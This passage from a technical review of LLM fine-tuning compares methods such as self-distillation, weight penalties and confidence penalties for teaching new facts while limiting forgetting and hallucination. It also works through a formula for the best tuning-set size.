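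The loss in the last step is

loss = next-token loss + λ × τ² × average over tokens of KL(q ‖ p), with KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) × log[q(v) / p(v)].

Here q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the model being trained assign to token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

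Suppose the tuning set places the invented town of Bergadena in Greece. The teacher, which has never heard of it, gives Italy a probability of 0.50, Spain 0.30 and Greece 0.05. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing until Greece is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. In the simplest case, with λ = 1 and τ = 1, the combined loss is lowest when

p(v) = [1 + q(v)] / 2 for the correct answer, and q(v) / 2 for every other token.

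This gives Greece 0.525, Italy 0.25 and Spain 0.15. Greece is now the most probable answer, so the model has learned the fact, but training stops raising Greece's probability much sooner, and Italy is still ahead of Spain. The figures change at τ = 0.5, but Greece is still the most probable answer.

The formula also shows that too heavy a penalty can stop the model from learning a new fact. If λ is 1.5 and the teacher is 90% sure of Italy, the loss is lowest when the model gives Italy a probability of 0.54 and Greece about 0.40, so it would never learn to prefer the new answer. In the experiments, λ = 1.5 protected old facts better but made the model much slower to learn new ones.

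With self-distillation at its default settings, held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak of 93%, compared with 15 points under ordinary SFT. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models ended at about 95% on held-out facts with self-distillation and 85–86% without it. Facts that a model only half knew benefited most. The small model answered 64% of these correctly before tuning, 43% after ordinary SFT and 58% after self-distillation. On the facts it knew only weakly, self-distillation did no better than ordinary SFT.

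When the teacher was a copy saved before any tuning, the model learned more slowly and had the worst held-out accuracy, perhaps because this teacher held it back from learning the format. Copies saved after more than one epoch protected old facts less well. The method requires running a second copy of the model on every batch. It also doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance, because every tuning question still comes with a confident answer.

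#### Why limiting changes to the weights works less well

A more obvious way to protect old knowledge is to keep the weights from changing much. Kaplan and colleagues tried several versions of this in the same experiment and kept the best setting for each.

| Method | Held-out facts | New facts learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
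| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that seem most important for old facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Their explanation follows from the associative-memory account, in which new facts about Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee change the weights by similar amounts, but only the first disturbs what the model knows about Milan. A penalty on the size of the change therefore restricts both about equally, and one strong enough to protect Milan also keeps the model from learning the new facts. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation, for instance, raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The method was also at a disadvantage, because properly judging which weights matter requires the pretraining data, and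 Kaplan and colleagues had to use tuning facts the model already knew instead.

The KL penalty acts directly on the scores for Greece and Italy, but it is also computed only on the tuning questions, none of which is about Milan. The explanation therefore works only if real and invented places have such similar representations that keeping predictions steady for one also keeps them steady for the other.

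Another experiment supports at least part of this. On 10,000 invented places with realistic names, ordinary SFT reduced held-out accuracy by about 10 points. Limiting the KL penalty to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position cut the drop to about 3 points, while limiting it to 76 random tokens left it at 10. The benefit seems to come from preserving the order of the plausible answers. Label smoothing, by contrast, spreads the probability it takes from the target token over the whole vocabulary.

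### A test on real instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues then tried self-distillation and attention-only training on the 15,000 Alpaca examples. To build a factual test, they had Llama 3.3 70B pick out the examples that contained facts and write a question about each one. They sorted the questions with SliCK and held out 229 HighlyKnown ones as the test. Both training methods used only the raw Alpaca data, without sorting it first. The researchers measured response quality by the preferred rate on AlpacaEval, which is how often a judge model prefers the response to a reference answer, with ties worth half.

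| Model | Factual accuracy after 5 epochs | Change from base model | Change from peak | Preferred rate after 4 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 82.0% | | | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | −2.6 points | −7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | +3.1 | −1.7 | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | +4.3 | −0.9 | 47.2% |

The 7.4-point loss is measured from the highest score any of the three runs reached, which was ordinary SFT's own 86.9% after three epochs. Compared with the base model, ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or about 6 of the 229 questions. The base model got just 82% of these supposedly well-known questions right, probably because the test presented them in a less helpful form than SliCK did. Tuning first raised the score by teaching the model to answer questions in this form, and later lowered it.

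Self-distillation scored 5.7 points higher than ordinary SFT, which is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the lead amounts to 13 questions from one run of each method. The difference in response quality between the two is too small to be meaningful, since the same base model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% in three AlpacaEval runs. Attention-only training probably reduced response quality somewhat.

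### Learning from the model's own answers

Self-distillation can also supply the new material. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the same model with a worked answer in its prompt.

1. The model writes its own response to a question without seeing the worked answer.
2. The teacher, which does see it, gives its own probabilities for each token of that response.
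3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's, using

loss = average over the model's own responses y of log[p(y | question) / p_teacher(y | question, worked answer)].

Suppose the question is where Benedict is located and the model starts to answer "Texas". The teacher has "Hubbard County" in its prompt, so it gives "Texas" a low probability and "Hubbard" a high one, and the update shifts the model's probabilities in the same direction. The method has no separate loss for matching the correct answer. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the KL term reversed, and they let the teacher's weights slowly follow those of the model being trained.

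One method trains a model to imitate a teacher, which is the original model with a worked answer in its prompt. Its proponents argue that this harms old abilities less than SFT because the teacher stays closer to the original model. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the examples without help and all of them with a worked answer in the prompt. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 1.26 after SFT on the same data and 0.68 for the prompted teacher. However, a model trained to imitate the teacher could still drift further from the original than the teacher does.

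They also tested learning new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's pretraining. Across skills and facts, they report higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with SFT. When they trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones, whereas the SFT model got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next.

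The teacher can pass on only what it can do when shown the answer, and the model must generate new responses throughout training, which takes more compute than training on fixed ones. Two later papers qualify the result. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method treats the teacher as the complete target, and so favours learning over keeping old abilities as strongly as the method allows. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis, little difference between self-distillation and SFT when a model learns a single task, so any advantage should appear mainly when a model learns several tasks in sequence.

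### Penalising confidence in doubtful claims

Another approach leaves most of each response alone and changes the loss only on the words that state facts. The simplest version skips the doubtful ones, so that the model isn't trained to produce them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, go further and push the model's confidence in them down. They split each response into sentences, extract the facts and give every sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1. A sentence inherits the risk of any sentence it depends on. The loss becomes

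loss = next-token loss + λ × average over factual tokens of risk × [−log(1 − p)],

where p is the model's probability for the token in the training response. The added term grows quickly as p approaches 1, so it mostly affects claims about which the model is already sure.

The penalty applies only if the token is the model's top choice and would stay so after its probability was multiplied by 1 − risk. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.05. With a risk of 0.4, the token would drop to 0.54 and the runner-up would rise to 0.23, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.7, the token would drop to 0.27 and the runner-up would rise to 0.365, so the penalty doesn't apply. Tokens in a sentence with a risk of 1 never receive the penalty, so the model learns the riskiest claims as it would in ordinary SFT.

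With λ = 0.1, the average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Average scores on general tests did not fall. The gain for Qwen3 4B could be chance, since the method did worse than ordinary SFT at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. The same comparison included SEAL, which lets the model give a special rejection token instead of a doubtful answer. SEAL gained 2 points on Qwen3 8B, lost 1 on Qwen3 4B and made no difference on Llama 3.1 8B.

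These results are weak evidence about facts the model recalls from memory. Two of the tests gave the model five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked whether its text agreed with a supplied reference. The risk score also measures how well supported a claim is, not whether the model knows it. A true but unfamiliar fact, such as that dark matter makes up 85% of matter, could get a low risk score and no penalty.

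### Teaching in stages

Facts that PaLM 2-S already partly knew made the best fine-tuning data for it, and Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a two-stage method on this finding in *Gradual Learning*.

1. Sort the questions with SliCK and tune on the MaybeKnown ones until accuracy peaks.
2. Sort all the questions again with the tuned model.
3. Tune on those that are now MaybeKnown, and add a random 20% of those that are now HighlyKnown in each epoch.

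Li and colleagues hoped that the first stage would also improve the model's knowledge of other facts, and to some extent it did. With Qwen2 7B, about 10,400 of the 97,800 WeaklyKnown or Unknown questions moved up to MaybeKnown or better, although the model had not trained on them. But about 5,300 also moved up when Li and colleagues sorted the questions twice with the untuned model, because SliCK uses random prompts and samples. Roughly half of the apparent progress may therefore be noise. After the first stage, 9% of the HighlyKnown facts fell below MaybeKnown, while none did when the untuned model was retested.

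The second stage raised test accuracy from 33.0% to 33.8% for Qwen2 and from 39.2% to 39.6% for Llama 3 8B, and further rounds on Qwen2 gave no improvement. These gains are small given that the stage required sorting about 169,000 questions again. Li and colleagues also picked the best epoch by its score on the test set, which inflates the reported accuracy of both stages.

A developer with many new facts to add can instead teach them before SFT through continued pretraining, which trains the base model on more ordinary documents. The facts in the later tuning examples are then no longer unknown to the model. Becker and colleagues consider continued pretraining, or letting the model retrieve documents when it answers, better suited to adding facts than SFT. They reason that a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably, and the SFT stage is comparatively small.

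*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested whether such knowledge survives later tuning. It applied the same SFT and DPO to the original OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and to versions with continued pretraining, most of them on 6 billion tokens. All the versions with continued pretraining beat the original OLMo model on questions about events before and after its training cutoff, and the version trained on more text gained more. DPO improved OLMo further but slightly hurt Llama.

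Continued pretraining can still damage old facts, however, because it also changes the weights that store them. A common precaution is replay. For instance, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) mixes in general pretraining text at a rate of 0.1 while teaching models a set of stories, before SFT and reinforcement learning. But replay only partly protected old facts in the small model studied by Zucchet and colleagues.

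## What does this imply for the best dataset size?

A tuning set has a best size only if adding examples eventually does more harm than good. The benefit of extra examples usually levels off, because a model needs only a limited number to learn a format or style. If the harm keeps growing after that, performance peaks at a finite size, but if the harm stays near zero, a larger set at worst wastes compute.

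### A formula for the peak

The formula below puts numbers on this argument. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. For a tuning set of N distinct examples,

net gain = b × (1 − e^(−N/N₀)) − h × u × f × N.

The first term is the benefit of tuning, which is at most b percentage points. The model gets 63% of that maximum from N₀ examples and 95% from 3N₀. The second term is the harm, where u is the share of examples whose fact the base model doesn't know, f is the fraction of those facts that the model learns during training, and h is the accuracy on known facts that the model loses for each new fact it learns.

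At size N, one more example adds (b / N₀) × e^(−N/N₀) and costs h × u × f. The net gain peaks where the two are equal, which gives

N* = N₀ × ln[b / (N₀ × h × u × f)].

Only h is based on a direct measurement. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, training on 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 15 points, so h = 15 / 8,000 = 0.001875. (The model learned about 95% of those facts, so the loss per learned fact was closer to 0.002.) The values b = 10 and N₀ = 2,000 are guesses, and f = 1 means the model learns every unknown fact.

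With these values, the first example adds 10 / 2,000 = 0.005 points. If 20% of the examples are unknown, each example costs 0.2 × 0.001875 = 0.000375 points on average, and

N* = 2,000 × ln(0.005 / 0.000375) = 2,000 × 2.59 ≈ 5,200.

If only 2% are unknown, the harm per example is ten times smaller and N* is about 9,800. The table gives the net gain, in points, at several dataset sizes.

| Examples | Benefit | Net gain, 20% unknown | Net gain, 2% unknown |
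| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 5,200 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 9,800 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 52,000 | 10.0 | −9.5 | 8.1 |

Cutting the unknown share tenfold less than doubles the best size, because the best size depends on the share only through a logarithm. Each halving of u, f or h adds only N₀ × ln 2, or about 1,400 examples. The unknown share has a much larger effect on how many points are lost by using too much data. Going from the best size to 52,000 examples loses about 17 points when 20% are unknown and 1.5 points when 2% are.

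As u or f approaches zero, N* grows without limit. There is no finite best size if the tuning set contains only familiar facts, or if training stops before the model learns the unfamiliar ones. The best size is zero if even the first example does more harm than good. Suppose the 10 points of benefit required 100 times as many examples, so that N₀ = 200,000. Then any set in which the model learns a new fact from more than about 2.7% of the examples would do net harm from the start.

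### What the formula assumes

Several of the assumptions are strong.

- **A point is a point.** The formula subtracts factual accuracy from instruction-following as if a point of one were worth a point of the other. If a point of factual accuracy matters twice as much, the best size with 20% unknown examples falls from 5,200 to 3,800. If it matters ten times as much, which a developer of a medical assistant might well think, it falls to about 600.
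- **New examples resemble the old ones.** The share u stays the same as the set grows, which is roughly true if the examples come from one source.
- **The fraction learned doesn't depend on size.** This is reasonable if the number of epochs is fixed. If the number of steps is fixed, f probably falls as the set grows.
- **One learning curve covers every skill.** A model may learn the question-and-answer format from a few hundred examples and still be improving at mathematics after several hundred thousand.
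- **All unknown facts do equal harm.** The experiment with invented places contradicts this, since a million random identifiers cost the model at most 4 points.
- **Each unknown example contains one unknown fact.** That is true of one-line answers but not of instruction data.

The last assumption matters most for real tuning sets. About a fifth of the checkable claims that Becker and colleagues found in Open Assistant were unknown to Qwen 3 4B, or about 2.4 per example. In the formula, u is the number per example, not the fraction, so the best size would be about 240 examples, which is hard to believe given how much LIMA gained from 1,000. The likely mistake is using a value of h measured on one-line answers, where the fact is the whole response, for paragraphs where it is a few words among hundreds.

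### Is the harm proportional to the number of new facts?

Gekhman and colleagues described the rise in hallucination as linear, but they varied the share of unknown examples at only one dataset size. The freezing experiments by Kaplan and colleagues are a better test of linearity, because the number of facts learned ranged from under 100 to more than 7,000, depending on which part of the small Qwen model they trained. The last column below is based on a straight line between the runs with the fewest and the most facts learned, which has a slope of 0.002 points per fact.

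| Part of the network trained | New facts learned | Held-out accuracy | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention layers | 80 | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrix only | 690 | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Feed-forward layers, the other two matrices | 1,940 | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| All of the feed-forward layers | 7,530 | 78.2% | 78.2% |

The two middle runs fall within about a point of the line, so the harm seems roughly proportional to the number of facts learned, up to several thousand, at least in this one small model. The runs also differ in which weights changed, so the number of facts learned may not be the only cause.

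Harm stops being proportional to the number of new facts well before a million. In the place-name experiment, the loss was 10.3 points at 10,000 name-like places and 39 points at a million. A hundredfold increase in new facts raised the loss less than fourfold, so the average harm per fact fell by a factor of 26. Proportional harm would have meant an impossible loss of 1,030 points. Some levelling off is inevitable, because a model can't lose more facts than it has, but the loss at a million was still well short of that limit.

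A curve that passes through both measurements is

harm = 0.72 × (number of new facts learned)^0.29,

which nearly doubles the harm for every tenfold increase. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, though this one also gives about 5 points at 1,000 facts, which agrees with the drop of several points that Kaplan and colleagues saw at small scales. Putting it into the formula in place of the linear term gives a best size of about 5,800 examples with 20% unknown and 7,500 with 2% unknown, compared with 5,200 and 9,800 before.

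So the location of the peak depends mostly on N₀, which sets how quickly the benefit arrives, and barely on which law of harm is right. The law of harm does change how far results fall past the peak. With 20% unknown examples, a set of 52,000 now ends 4 points below the best result instead of 17. If real harm levels off in this way, a tuning set ten times too large would be only a modest mistake.

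### Small and large datasets compared directly

Ghosh and colleagues report the comparison that seems to favour small datasets most strongly. They gave Llama 2 models 800 open-ended prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher on factuality than models fully fine-tuned on 52,000 or 326,000. A LoRA model trained on general instructions also beat a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples on medical questions.

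However, the training method changed along with the size, and in the medical test the subject of the data changed too. A fairer test of size keeps the method fixed. When Ghosh and colleagues did this with LoRA, using 52 or 326 times as many examples made no significant difference to any of the five scores. Training took three epochs in batches of 32, so the largest set also meant about 30,600 steps, compared with 94 for the smallest, and the extra steps did no visible harm.

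This result fits an f close to zero, since their LoRA models barely departed from the base model's predictions and so probably learned few new facts. Learning so little also limits how much the models can gain from the data. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B beat every 7-billion-parameter model in the study, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute either to reinforcement learning or to a better and larger tuning set.

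To compare datasets, Becker and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B separately on the 3,468 Open Assistant examples and on Tülu 3, a mixture of nearly a million examples from the Allen Institute for AI. The numbers of false claims below are calculated from the published figures and rounded.

| | Open Assistant | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildHalu claims supported | 76.6% | 79.1% |
| WildHalu, true and false claims | 8,059 and 2,500 | 6,452 and 1,700 |
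| Biography claims supported | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Biography, true and false claims | 5,061 and 9,000 | 2,689 and 5,100 |
| Average of four general tests | 69.8 | 74.2 |

The larger set made the model slightly more accurate on one factual test and slightly less accurate on the other. It changed length much more. The model wrote about half as many claims per biography, and nearly the same share of them were true. The gain on general tests came almost entirely from following formatting instructions, where the score rose from 57.5 to 71.7, and from programming, where it rose from 83.8 to 89.3. The school mathematics score fell by about 3 points.

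Becker and colleagues rightly conclude that more data alone doesn't remove hallucination. But the comparison is also evidence against the idea that more data makes it much worse. If harm is linear and h = 0.001875, a set of nearly a million examples could do as little as 2 points of harm only if the model learned an unknown fact from at most about one example in 900. So either the model learned very few of the unfamiliar facts in Tülu 3, or the harm per fact was far smaller than in the controlled experiments. The datasets also differ in almost everything besides size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding examples.

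#### Random subsets of one dataset

Drawing smaller sets at random from a larger one solves that problem, because the mix of sources, and so probably the share of unknown facts, stays about the same. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the mixture, reports such an experiment. Average performance improved up to the full set, with large gains in mathematics, but performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell as the set grew.

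This is the closest match to the pattern the formula describes, with one curve still rising and another falling. The full set is not necessarily the best size, though. The average had not yet peaked, and the developers stopped there because they had set aside their other prompts for preference training. The falling curve is also a poor measure of lost knowledge, since a model can endorse a popular myth without forgetting any facts. Each run lasted two epochs, so models trained on larger sets also took more steps. In a separate test on an earlier mixture, training for more than two epochs did not improve results further, which suggests that the gains came from the new examples rather than the extra steps.

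The same developers removed parts of the mixture one at a time. Removing the mathematics, safety, chat or synthetic "persona" data lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 12 tests by 1.2 to 2.1 points, more than the 0.3 points that separated five runs with different random seeds. But its score on PopQA, which asks short factual questions without supplying documents, was 29.3 with the full mixture and stayed between 28.9 and 29.5 whichever part was missing. Adding those parts therefore improved the model's skills without visibly reducing its recall of facts.

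Random subsets can also correct a false impression that smaller datasets are better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that smaller versions of its training corpus seemed to do better than larger ones until a controlled test showed that the versions also differed in content. A fourfold difference in size had almost no effect on the average score, which was 69.0 with 15,607 reasoning examples drawn at random from a pool of 62,562 and 69.5 with the whole pool. Choosing the 15,607 best-structured examples instead also gave 69.5.

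The benefit can also flatten out at much larger sizes. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) combined the Tülu mixture with another large set, SmolTalk, to get 1.98 million examples. A Llama model tuned on the combination did slightly better than one tuned on Tülu alone but worse than one tuned on SmolTalk alone. A SmolLM model tuned on the combination gained only 0.24% over one tuned on SmolTalk alone. For both models, a smaller set chosen from the two datasets for quality and variety beat the full combination.

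#### Varying the number of unknown facts

None of those subset experiments measured how many of the facts were new to the base model. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) varied that number in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, on 1, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 3,000 questions that it couldn't answer. The questions came from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and training used LoRA at rank 1 for 10 epochs. The model learned nearly all the new facts, including 98% of the 3,000, but its TruthfulQA score fell as the number of new facts grew.

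They also sorted about 21,000 DBpedia facts into unknown, sometimes known and always known, before and after tuning. The rate at which facts moved to a lower category was 0.053 after training on one new fact, 0.245 after 10 and 0.148 after 50. Harm proportional to the number of facts would not rise and then fall. Pletenev and colleagues found that a model trained on data skewed towards a few answers starts to give those answers too often. A set of 10 facts is easily skewed, so a very small tuning set can carry a risk that the formula leaves out.

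Their attempt to dilute the unknown facts with known ones shows how u and f can move together. With 10 known examples added for each of the 3,000 unknown ones, the model learned only 48% of the unknown facts in the same 10 epochs. Training on the resulting 33,000 examples took 11 times as many steps, but a smaller share of the examples was unknown and the model learned less of that share. In this setting, adding known examples made the dataset larger but slowed the learning of new facts.

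On real instruction data, Wu and colleagues' results with LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers, are still the clearest case of a larger set producing less accurate answers. The effect disappeared when they removed the unfamiliar claims. However, their number of training steps also grew with the data. No experiment in this group varied only the number of distinct examples, with a fixed number of steps, and counted how many known facts the model lost.

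### What to measure before adding data

The published values of b, N₀ and h won't match any particular project, so developers have to estimate the trade-off from their own data and model. They can estimate most of it by measuring the share of unknown facts, the fraction of those facts that the model learns, and the loss on held-out facts.

A sample is enough to estimate the share of unknown facts in a dataset. At the prices Becker and colleagues paid, testing 500 responses claim by claim would cost about $6 and cover around 5,700 checkable claims, which would give the share to within one or two percentage points. The estimate applies only to the base model tested, though on the same data the share for OLMo 3 7B, 19.3%, was close to that for Qwen 3 4B.

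The result depends heavily on what counts as knowing a claim. Becker and colleagues also applied looser and stricter rules to the same answers. Under the loosest rule, 15% of the checkable claims in Open Assistant were unknown. Under the strictest, which required the model to recall a claim in both answers to at least three of the five questions, 46% were unknown. The team then tuned a model on each version, keeping the number of training refusals at 100. The share of supported claims in biographies was 43.2% with the loosest rule, 43.9% with the standard one and 49.8% with the strictest. On WildHalu, the strictest rule did no better than the standard one. A developer should therefore test two thresholds and treat the results as a range.

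The developer can measure the fraction learned in a pilot run by asking the model the tuning-set questions again after training and scoring the known and unknown ones separately. If the model answers the known questions but few of the unknown ones, the unfamiliar data has probably done little damage so far. If it answers most of the unknown ones, and the aim was not to teach them, it makes sense to reduce the number of epochs before reducing the amount of data. In the Alpaca experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the same dataset first raised accuracy on known facts and then lowered it.

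The test set must be large enough to detect the loss of held-out facts. With the 229 questions that Kaplan and colleagues used, chance could move a score of 80% by 2 or 3 points. With 2,000 questions, the margin is under 1 point. The questions should cover the same kinds of subject as the new data, because fine-tuning mostly damages facts that resemble the ones being learned. They should also include facts that the base model only sometimes gets right, since the model loses those first. Comparing each answer with the base model's answer to the same question shows losses that gains on other questions would hide in the average.

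With those three measurements in place, a developer can tune on a random quarter, a random half and all of the available data. The series is worth running twice, once with a fixed number of epochs and once with a fixed number of steps, to see whether an effect comes from the examples or from the extra training.

The decision then depends on whether the last doubling helps more than it hurts. In the worked example with 20% unknown facts, going from 5,000 to 10,000 examples adds about 0.75 points of benefit but lowers factual accuracy by 1.9 points, so the developer should stop at 5,000 or remove the unfamiliar claims from the second batch. With 2% unknown facts, the same doubling lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points and is worth making. Differences this small are hard to measure, but they matter little near the peak. With 20% unknown facts, a set half or twice the best size ends only about a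 point below the best result.
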